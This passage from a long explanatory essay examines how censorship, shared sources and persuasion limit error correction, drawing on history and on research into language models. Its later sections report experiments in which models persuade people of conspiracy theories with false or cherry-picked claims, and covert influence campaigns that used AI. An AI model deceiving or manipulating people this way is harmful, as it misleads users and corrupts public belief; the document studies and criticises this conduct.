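*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They also filter text on subjects such as gay rights, arguing that because Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, what remains online reflects the law more than what Russians think. Such filtering gives developers some of the censor's power, and it cannot restore what Russians deleted or never dared to write, just as lifting the Index could not produce the books that Ricci might have written on mathematics.

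### Ways round the censor

People can also learn things from models that their own newspapers cannot print. In Pan and Xu's tests, GPT-4o refused none of the 145 questions asked in Chinese, and even DeepSeek refused only about a third. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, but people can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their connection, or run an open-weight model at home. Someone who suspects a slanted answer can ask the same question in English and have the reply translated within seconds. Because makers differ so much, someone refused by one model can usually try another, unless the models grow more alike.

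Access to uncensored information helps only people who look for it. To test how many do, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for eighteen months in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then paid some of the students small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news. Those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and their views of China's economy and government became more critical. The students' low demand for foreign news had helped censorship work, but a few months of reading it was enough to raise that demand.

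A language model may reach some of the students who would never open a foreign newspaper, because people ask it about all kinds of subjects. A student writing an essay on the architecture of Tiananmen Square could learn from an uncensored model what happened there in 1989, without looking for anything forbidden. If the model were censored, she could finish the essay without noticing that anything had been left out.

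## Dependence on a single source of ideas

Errors can go unnoticed even without censorship. When most people rely on the same source, method or doctrine, a state known as *monoculture*, they make the same mistakes. Even when they are free to object, they see nothing to object to. If an outsider does object, the people who judge the objection have probably learned the same mistake.

A source can be more accurate than any of its users and still make them worse at finding the mistakes that remain. Suppose five doctors each work out the dose of a drug independently, and each has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. All five are wrong in about one case in 400. In every other case, at least one of them has the right answer and can challenge the rest. Now suppose they all follow a handbook that is wrong only 5% of the time. Each doctor makes fewer mistakes, and patients benefit, but all five are now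 wrong together in one case in 20, with no colleague left to point out the error.

A shared source makes errors harder to notice, but it can also make them quicker to fix. Once somebody finds a mistake in the handbook, correcting it there corrects all five doctors at once.

### The Chinese civil service examinations

Imperial China got millions of men to study one doctrine mainly by offering them jobs, whereas the Soviet government imposed Lysenko's biology by force. China chose many of its officials by written examination, and no other career brought as much status as government office. In 1313 the Mongol rulers revived the examinations and based them on the Confucian classics as interpreted by the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) and his school. An earlier government had banned Zhu's teaching as "false learning" near the end of his life. The Ming and Qing dynasties kept his school's interpretation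 official until the Qing abolished the examinations in 1905.

Around 1500, about 1.5 million men in China, roughly 1% of the population, sat the county tests every two years, according to the historian Benjamin Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014). About 75,000 went on to the provincial examinations and 6,000 to those in the capital. The historian Ichisada Miyazaki counted about 431,000 characters in the classics, which would take a boy six years to memorize at 200 a day. Candidates also had to master a rigid form of composition called the "eight-legged essay". The examiners had passed the same tests, so a candidate who thought that Zhu Xi had misread Confucius had good reason not to say so in his essay.

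The system had merits. It judged people by what they wrote, at a time when birth decided most careers elsewhere. From the Song dynasty on, clerks recopied the papers so examiners could not recognize a candidate's handwriting. The Ming let merchants' sons compete for the first time, and from 1425 reserved a share of the highest degrees for northerners, who would otherwise have lost most of them to the richer south. About 20,000 officials with a shared written language and set of principles governed well over 100 million people. Elman's encyclopedia entry *Examination Systems, China* concludes that the examinations were no obstacle to building a modern state.

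Historians disagree about how much social mobility the examinations provided. Ping-ti Ho, in *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), found that roughly 30% of the top graduates came from families with no degree holder in the previous three generations. Critics replied that he had not counted uncles and cousins, who often paid for a boy's schooling. Elman finds that peasants, traders and artisans, about 90% of the population, were not among the highest graduates, because their families could not afford the years of study. On his account, the system mostly rotated office among landowning, merchant and military families.

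He also doubts that it made everybody think alike. Tired examiners could not read every essay closely, and their rankings were haphazard. The Ming philosopher Wang Yangming taught a rival version of Confucianism to large audiences. Private academies became centres of dissent, although some suffered for it. By 1650, according to Elman's *Early Modern Classicism and Late Imperial China*, leading scholars had "decisively broken" with the official orthodoxy and begun to search for evidence instead.

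But their findings were slow to change the examinations. In the eighteenth century some officials wanted to stop examining candidates on the parts of the *Book of Documents* that Yan Ruoqu had exposed as forgeries. Another official, Zhuang Cunyu, objected that a central doctrine of orthodox ethics rested on a passage in them, and they stayed on the syllabus. Candidates still had to memorize them, even though scholars had published the evidence of forgery and largely accepted it.

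### Did the examinations hold back science?

Justin Yifu Lin's *The Needham Puzzle* (1995) makes the best-known case that the imperial examinations held back science in China. Lin argues that early inventions came mostly from the experience of farmers and craftsmen, which gave a country as populous as China an advantage. Modern science depended on mathematics and controlled experiments, which take years to learn, and China's most gifted young men were spending those years on the classics. Yasheng Huang told The China Project that the examinations are also central to his account of China's decline.

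According to Elman, the Mongols awarded only about 1,100 of the highest degrees, compared with more than 25,000 under the Ming. With so little chance of office, educated men took up medicine and other natural studies. This supports Lin, although Elman draws a different lesson from it.

The history of algebra provides another example. In 1248 the mathematician Li Ye, who had lost his post when the Mongols conquered northern China, finished a book that used an advanced method for setting up equations. When the Ming official Gu Yingxiang published an edition about three centuries later, he left out the method because he could not understand it. Knowledge of the method had faded because too few people kept studying it, not because anyone had banned it.

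But the examinations rejected about 95% of candidates, and Elman points out that many of these highly literate men became doctors, printers, astronomers or mathematicians. Some examination questions dealt with the calendar and mathematics. The Song dynasty was inventive and also held examinations, so holding examinations cannot be the whole explanation. The fixed syllabus may have mattered more, since Zhu Xi's school became official only after the Song fell.

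Shi (2024), in *The Long Shadow of the Imperial Examination System*, finds that the system drew talent away from science and technology under the Ming and Qing, but that its legacy increases innovation and business creation in China today, partly by raising levels of education. Both findings could be right, because a habit of study can outlast the syllabus that encouraged it, and people could apply that habit to subjects such as physics once the syllabus was gone.

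### When researchers share too much

Scientists have to share results, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in a simple model that a group can do better when its members know less about each other's work (*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, 2007).

He gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a well-understood treatment with a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. It is better, but by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results. If all four hear both results and revise their estimates by the standard rules of probability, the estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody uses the new treatment again. They learn nothing about it from further work on the old treatment, so they never discover their mistake.

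In the example, this outcome has a 16% chance. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's results, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%. She would then have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated groups with different patterns of contact, 10,000 times each. In a ring, each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, while in a complete network each saw everyone's. The ring took longer to agree but settled on the better treatment more often, because chance results misled only a few people at a time while others kept experimenting. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. In four of the five most reliable, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

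The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who devised the underlying model, had found something similar in infinitely large groups. Researchers in an endless line who see only their neighbours' results are certain to settle on the better option. If everyone can also see the results of a small "royal family", they are no longer certain to do so, because unlucky results in the family can mislead the whole line.

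*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the advantage of sparse networks depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average. The complete network found it in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds.

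So limiting contact helps only when the options are nearly equally good, the researchers are few and the data are scarce. Even then, as Rosenstock and colleagues point out, withholding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. Researchers could instead share all their data but require more evidence before they drop a treatment, or some of them could keep testing the unpopular one. In a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse, complete networks do better than rings.

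In a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters little for easy problems, and adds that some ways of preserving it slow agreement or split a community into hostile camps. The restriction to hard problems matters less than it might seem, because easy errors rarely last long in any network, and those that survive for generations are mostly hard ones. *Group problem solving* suggests a compromise in which semi-isolated groups develop their own approaches but still pass on good solutions. Early modern Europe somewhat resembled this, with many states that shared one Republic of Letters.

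### An adviser that learns from its users

A language model that millions of people consult has some of the influence of Bala and Goyal's royal family, but it also learns from the people it advises. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can cause *lock-in*, when a belief, value or regime is so entrenched that ordinary criticism can no longer change it.

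Their model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate some quantity, such as the benefit of a drug. Each round has three parts:

1. Each user makes a new observation, which contains some random error, and adds it to her earlier ones.
2. The adviser combines the users' latest beliefs into its own.
3. Each user combines her observations with the adviser's latest belief.

The weight λ1 measures how much the adviser trusts each user's belief, and λ2 measures how much each user trusts the adviser's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own, while a weight of 0.1 means treating it as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence claimed for it.

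The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. The adviser's belief is already partly based on the user's own, but she treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The adviser then absorbs her added confidence and passes it on to everyone, including her.

Take *N* = 101, so that there are 100 users, and set both weights to 0.1. If every user becomes more confident by one unit, the adviser's confidence rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. It then gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit back to each user, so the echo neither grows nor fades. With weights of 0.11, each user gets back 1.21 units, and after twenty trips round the loop the original unit has become 45. With weights of 0.09, she gets back 0.81, and after twenty trips almost nothing is left. In general, the echo grows when

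(*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

New observations add only a fixed amount of evidence each round. If the product is 1 or less, this evidence eventually prevails and the users reach the truth. If it is greater than 1, repetition of the earliest observations soon outweighs anything new, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles permanently on a false value.

"False" here means not exactly true, however, so the error may be tiny. With weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply a final belief about as accurate as the average of the first twenty or so rounds of observations, roughly 2,000 observations in all. Its typical error is about 2% of the error in a single observation. The danger is much greater if the users all begin with the same mistake, or if the facts change later, because no amount of new evidence can then change their beliefs. The model assumes that users' errors are independent,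 but a shared source prevents this.

The threshold is also harder to reach than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They call it a fairly weak condition because 100 users and their adviser need to trust each other at a level only slightly above 0.1. But an adviser with a million users is unlikely to give each of them as much weight as an adviser with a hundred would, and the researchers acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If the adviser averages its users' beliefs, λ1 is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1, which means users must trust the adviser more than their own observations. Many people probably do on subjects they know little about, such as drug interactions, but not on whether their own street floods.

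The assumption that users count their own views twice is realistic, since few people know what a company trained its model on. The assumptions that users never talk to each other and that the adviser learns only from what they tell it are less realistic. Real models also learn from textbooks, experiments and computer-checked proofs, which don't change with users' opinions.

### Simulations and chat logs

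Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using language instead of equations. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view, after which each simulated person reconsidered. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the group started as two opposed camps with an average near the middle and ended at about 0.9.

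These simulated people received no new evidence, unlike the users in the equations, so it isn't surprising that they came to agree. Their move to extremes is more interesting, but GPT-4.1 Nano played every part, so it may reflect how that model behaves rather than how people do.

To study real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. In all three cases where they had data, the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of either model. They then followed individual heavy users to rule out changes in who was using the site. All six measures pointed to less variety after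 updates, but only two effects were statistically significant.

A narrower range of concepts does not imply false beliefs, and people may have found that the new versions suited some tasks better than others. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and think AI companies are best placed to settle the question, because they can randomly assign users to different versions.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) argues that the loop can also work without retraining, because people read a model's phrases and reuse them. It cites estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. It also cites an experiment in which ideas from AI made stories more alike, but writers had no reason to stop using them because readers judged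 their individual stories more creative.

### What AI tools did to research topics

Scientists who use AI seem to face similar incentives. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a trained language model to identify research that had used AI, and found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

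The researchers compared the range of topics using software that places each paper at a point in an abstract space, with similar papers close together. They measured the distance from the centre of each sample of papers to its furthest point. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. AI work clustered where data were plentiful, which leaves out questions such as how a phenomenon first arose.

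Papers that built on the same AI study also cited each other 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI study. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds". It may matter more for error correction than the narrower range does, because people who work on the same problem without reading each other's work are unlikely to find each other's mistakes.

The figures compare AI papers with other papers, which made up more than 99% of the total, so they don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that used any one tool, such as an electron microscope, would probably cover less ground than all the rest. Science as a whole narrows only if AI work replaces other work. The career rewards make that plausible, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, partly because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The rewards did persist when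 they compared scientists with similar early careers.

Much of the AI in the study also predates chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognize images. These need large datasets, so scientists naturally used them where such data existed. A language model can help with a question that only ten papers address, so it might widen the range of topics. But it might also suggest the same popular question to everyone who asks what to study next. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the first years of language models, but call that part of the analysis preliminary.

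*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) offers a more hopeful theory, in which an initial loss of variety could lead to more new ideas later. If AI puts the findings of different fields into the same plain language, people can combine them more easily. Ghafouri expects this increase in new ideas only if people select and rework what AI gives them. Nobody has yet tested whether it happens.

### How often models make the same mistakes

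If different models made different mistakes, their users could correct each other even if each trusted her own model completely. But several studies suggest that models' mistakes overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, so as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice because more models share them.

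*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all fifteen was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

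*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Averaging three equally good forecasters cuts their typical error by about 32% if their errors correlate at 0.2, but by only 8% if they correlate at 0.77.

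This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it a low probability, so they will all be wrong in the same direction. Even two forecasters who knew the true odds of every event would have identical errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects chance, and the figure for people may come from other kinds of estimate. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. The legal test is better evidence because the content of Colombian law does not depend on chance, though a badly worded question could mislead both people and models.

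Different models can make the same errors because companies train them on much of the same web text, including the state media that Waight and colleagues traced, and use similar methods. Some companies also train on the output of other companies' models. A false claim that is common on the web can therefore reach users of every model, and asking a second model will seem to confirm it, as Hume's unanimous historians seemed to confirm the date of Caesar's death.

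### Using several models

The Colombian results still suggest a good use for several models. All fifteen failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, so a lawyer who looked up the statute whenever any of them disagreed could, in principle, catch nearly every error. She would have to look up a great many statutes, and she would miss the errors where all the models gave the same wrong answer. But using the models to decide where to check is much closer to Popper's advice to call the prime minister's office than counting their votes is.

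Variety among models may also slow the decay that can occur when developers train models on other models' text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small language model. After training, each copy wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again and retrained them, for ten rounds in all. After each round, they tested how well the copies could predict real Wikipedia text.

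The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The sixteen copies started badly because each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved. A larger model and more data increased the advantage of variety. Variety still helped when a tenth of each round's text came from the original articles, although real models learn from a much larger share of human writing.

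These models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the number of models that worked best in the experiment is weak evidence of how many the world needs. The tradeoff resembles the one in Zollman's ring, where a group that learned more slowly was more often right in the end. But people choose a model for how well it works today, and in the experiment a single model worked best for the first two or three rounds.

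## Persuasion by those who control a medium

The wrong dose that five doctors read in the handbook was an accidental error. If a drug company published the handbook, it could mislead them deliberately, and it wouldn't need to ban any other book as long as most doctors read this one.

Persuasion is also how societies correct themselves. Diodotus saved the people of Mytilene by persuading an assembly that had just heard Cleon argue for killing them, so every citizen could compare the two speeches. Persuasion prevents correction when people can't make that comparison because one side reaches far more of them or chooses which true facts they see. Objectors can still speak, but most of the people who should judge the objection never hear it, or hear it only alongside large amounts of evidence chosen to rebut it.

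### German radio before and after Hitler took office

German radio is an unusually good test of how much it matters who controls a medium, because control changed hands in 1933 while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same.

From 1926, German rules kept party politics off the air. In 1929 nationalists, including the Nazis, forced a referendum against Germany's reparations payments, and the government responded with political broadcasts in its own favour. Over the next three years it gave almost no airtime to the Nazis or the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke on it sixteen times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

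In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied some 950 districts at the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933. They calculated the strength of the radio signal in each district from the position and power of each transmitter and the terrain around it. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and bad reception, adjusting for population, religion, occupations, distance from the nearest city and votes cast in 1924, before most people had radio.

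The Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good radio reception while the Weimar government controlled the broadcasts, and faster in those places once Hitler controlled them. The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930 and 43.9% in March 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio they would have won 22.3% and 41.0%. The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of what the party gained in the four months before that election.

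Reception made no detectable difference to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics. The reversal also appears when the researchers use the same map of signal strength for both elections, so a permanent difference between well-served and badly served districts cannot explain it. Something that helped the Nazis in well-served districts only in early 1933 could explain the 1933 part of the reversal. That February, the government was arresting Communist leaders and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings, perhaps more in some districts than in others. The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions, because they are estimated by comparison with a hypothetical Germany without radio, and every district had some subscribers.

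Assuming that four voters listened to each licensed set, Adena and colleagues also estimated that the government's broadcasts persuaded about 37% of listeners in 1930 and the Nazis' about 10% in 1933. The government had the easier task, since it was asking people not to vote for extremists, and they could comply by staying at home. The Nazi campaign was also shorter, and it was aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. The gap therefore doesn't show that the truth about Hitler was more convincing than his propaganda.

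The Weimar governments made the takeover easier. In the second half of 1932 they put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and made every station carry a daily hour of ministers' speeches. Hitler inherited this arrangement within months. Keeping extremists off the air had probably reduced the Nazi vote, but the policy could work only as long as the Nazis did not hold the chancellorship.

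Controlling the radio did not let the Nazis persuade everybody. Adena and colleagues found that their anti-Semitic broadcasts increased letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews, which before 1942 mostly followed denunciations by neighbours. The effect was strongest in towns whose inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time but no massacre, the broadcasts seem to have reduced both letters and deportations. Listeners there who knew that the anti-Semitic message was false may have come to distrust the broadcaster.

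### How tobacco companies used honest research

The American tobacco industry never controlled a medium in this way, and its critics could publish freely. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to describe how the heads of six tobacco companies then hired a public relations firm and agreed to fight science with science. They set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet that emphasized favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The industry also paid for new research and published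 the results that suited it, although its own scientists had already linked smoking to disease.

Oreskes and Conway argue that this strategy delayed action against smoking. It is hard to tell from the history alone whether the strategy caused the delay, because many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a model to test whether selecting true results could by itself mislead people who reason well.

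They started from Zollman's medical researchers, who have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. They added policy makers, who run no trials but correctly revise their beliefs based on whatever results reach them, and a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. The propagandist invents nothing, and the researchers are all honest.

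Suppose that twenty researchers each try the new treatment on ten patients, and that it works 55% of the time. Everyone knows that the true success rate is either 55% or 45%, but not which. On average, a trial has one more success than failures, which is weak evidence for the 55% rate. But by chance, about 26% of trials have more failures than successes, and the propagandist sends all of these to the policy makers. Across the twenty researchers, the trials he sends contain on average about sixteen more failures than successes.

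In this model only the difference between successes and failures matters. A policy maker who follows ten researchers directly hears of ten more successes than failures from them, but sixteen more failures than successes from the propagandist, so she becomes more and more certain that the new treatment is worse, which is false. To become more certain of the truth, she has to follow at least sixteen of the twenty researchers, or nine if she can avoid counting the same trial twice. In the simulations too, policy makers often became nearly certain that the new treatment was worse while the researchers became nearly certain that it was better.

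Larger trials are a better defence than more trials. With 100 patients, about 13% of trials point the wrong way, but with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand do, so the propagandist has almost nothing to send. Adding researchers who run small trials can make matters worse, because they give him more unlucky results while the policy maker still has time to follow only a few people.

A propagandist who pays for his own trials has the opposite preference: he wants many small trials rather than one large one. If he can afford 1,000 patients and puts them all in one trial, it will almost certainly show that the new treatment works. If he runs 1,000 trials with one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450 of them, and he can publish only those. Requiring researchers to register trials in advance would expose this selective publication. It would not stop the method used in the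 tobacco industry's pamphlet, because those trials were already public.

Slow agreement made the researchers in Zollman's ring more reliable, but Weatherall and colleagues found that it can harm the public. A longer debate gives a propagandist more time to spread results that are misleading by chance.

The model leaves out readers who consider the pamphlet's source. A policy maker who knows that tobacco companies selected the studies can discount them, and many people eventually did. On the other hand, the model assumes that people reason correctly and do not want to keep smoking.

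### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a pamphlet, a language model can answer the objection that a particular doctor has in mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of nineteen models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

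The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Telling the model about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though many people had feared that AI would persuade by exploiting personal data. Using ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points. Telling the model to give lots of facts and evidence made a bigger difference, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Asking it to reframe the issue in terms of the participant's moral values worked less well than giving it no strategy.

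Further training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money and no permission from any AI company could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's ordinary product.

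The most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

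The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty factual claims in nine minutes soon runs out of accurate ones. If so, the listener is persuaded by the number of claims and has no time to check them.

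These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can out-persuade people who compete at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Models can also change how people feel about candidates, which is usually harder than changing their views on an issue they have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around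 ten points. These effects were larger than typical video advertisements produce, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, single this out as a concern. Models told to be honest can still make errors that hurt one side's voters more than the other's.

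### Truth or whoever gives the instructions

A hopeful result about AI persuasion came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The model answered each person's own reasons with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence could not change such people's minds.

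The model in that experiment always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the experiment could not show whether the model's success depended on arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for it or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's pro-conspiracy claims that were false.

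| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When the models were free to lie, they were about as good at promoting false theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's safeguards in GPT-4o made no noticeable difference. Claude raised belief in the theories more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. This fits the earlier finding that lies are not what persuades people, but three models are too few to prove it.

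GPT-5.2, the fourth newer model, usually argued against a theory when asked to argue for it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists instructions to mislead. The other three companies had not done so, or at least not for this purpose.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at misleading people and hardly affected its ability to correct them. This is the best evidence that AI persuasion can favour the truth. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. When it still argued for the theory, it raised belief by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. The tobacco industry's pamphlet used the same method, which a fact-checker cannot detect by examining each claim separately.

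Truth had some other advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change people's minds substantially. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, but only 7% did when it argued for one. Arguments against a theory also had much more effect on what people said they would post online. After hearing a theory refuted, many participants no longer wanted to share posts that supported it, whereas those whom a model had talked into a theory were only slightly more willing to promote it, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. If so, a false belief that AI creates will spread less than the number of people who hold it would suggest, at least until the belief becomes respectable.

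But participants liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial, probably in part because it argued for a theory they half believed. A company that trains its model on users' ratings would therefore reward the misleading conversations.

These experiments suggest that AI persuasion mostly serves whoever writes the instructions, though it has a modest bias towards truth that a developer can make much larger. They provide less evidence about people with firm opinions, because every participant started out unsure. They also do not show how long a false belief would last, because the researchers were ethically required to correct it straight afterwards.

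### From the laboratory to the public

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with an AI for several minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do so voluntarily. In the voter experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the AI's effects on real campaigns are therefore unclear. Knowing this may have made participants harder to persuade, so an AI that hid its aim might be more persuasive.

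OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models are the fullest public record of covert campaigns, and until recently most of them described failures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI: High Five* found thousands of comments from one network on TikTok and Facebook, none with more than nine replies, likes or shares. In June 2026 the company described a China-linked campaign against American data centres. OpenAI put it in its lowest category for impact, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, compared AI-written posts from a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, so the text itself probably did not decide their success.

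Two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 did better, though not in every respect. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, on which few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. In the first, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

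The Iranian campaign used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles about the war between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI's rating reflects their publication by real editors and is little evidence of whether readers changed their minds.

Neither campaign relied on the kind of conversation that works so well in experiments. The Russian centre seems to have succeeded largely because of its local employees, who wrote most of its material. They apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The official denials show that a claim had spread widely enough to worry a government, but a prompt denial is also a form of correction. OpenAI can study only the campaigns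 that use its own models and that it detects, so a competent group with an open-weight model would not appear in its reports.

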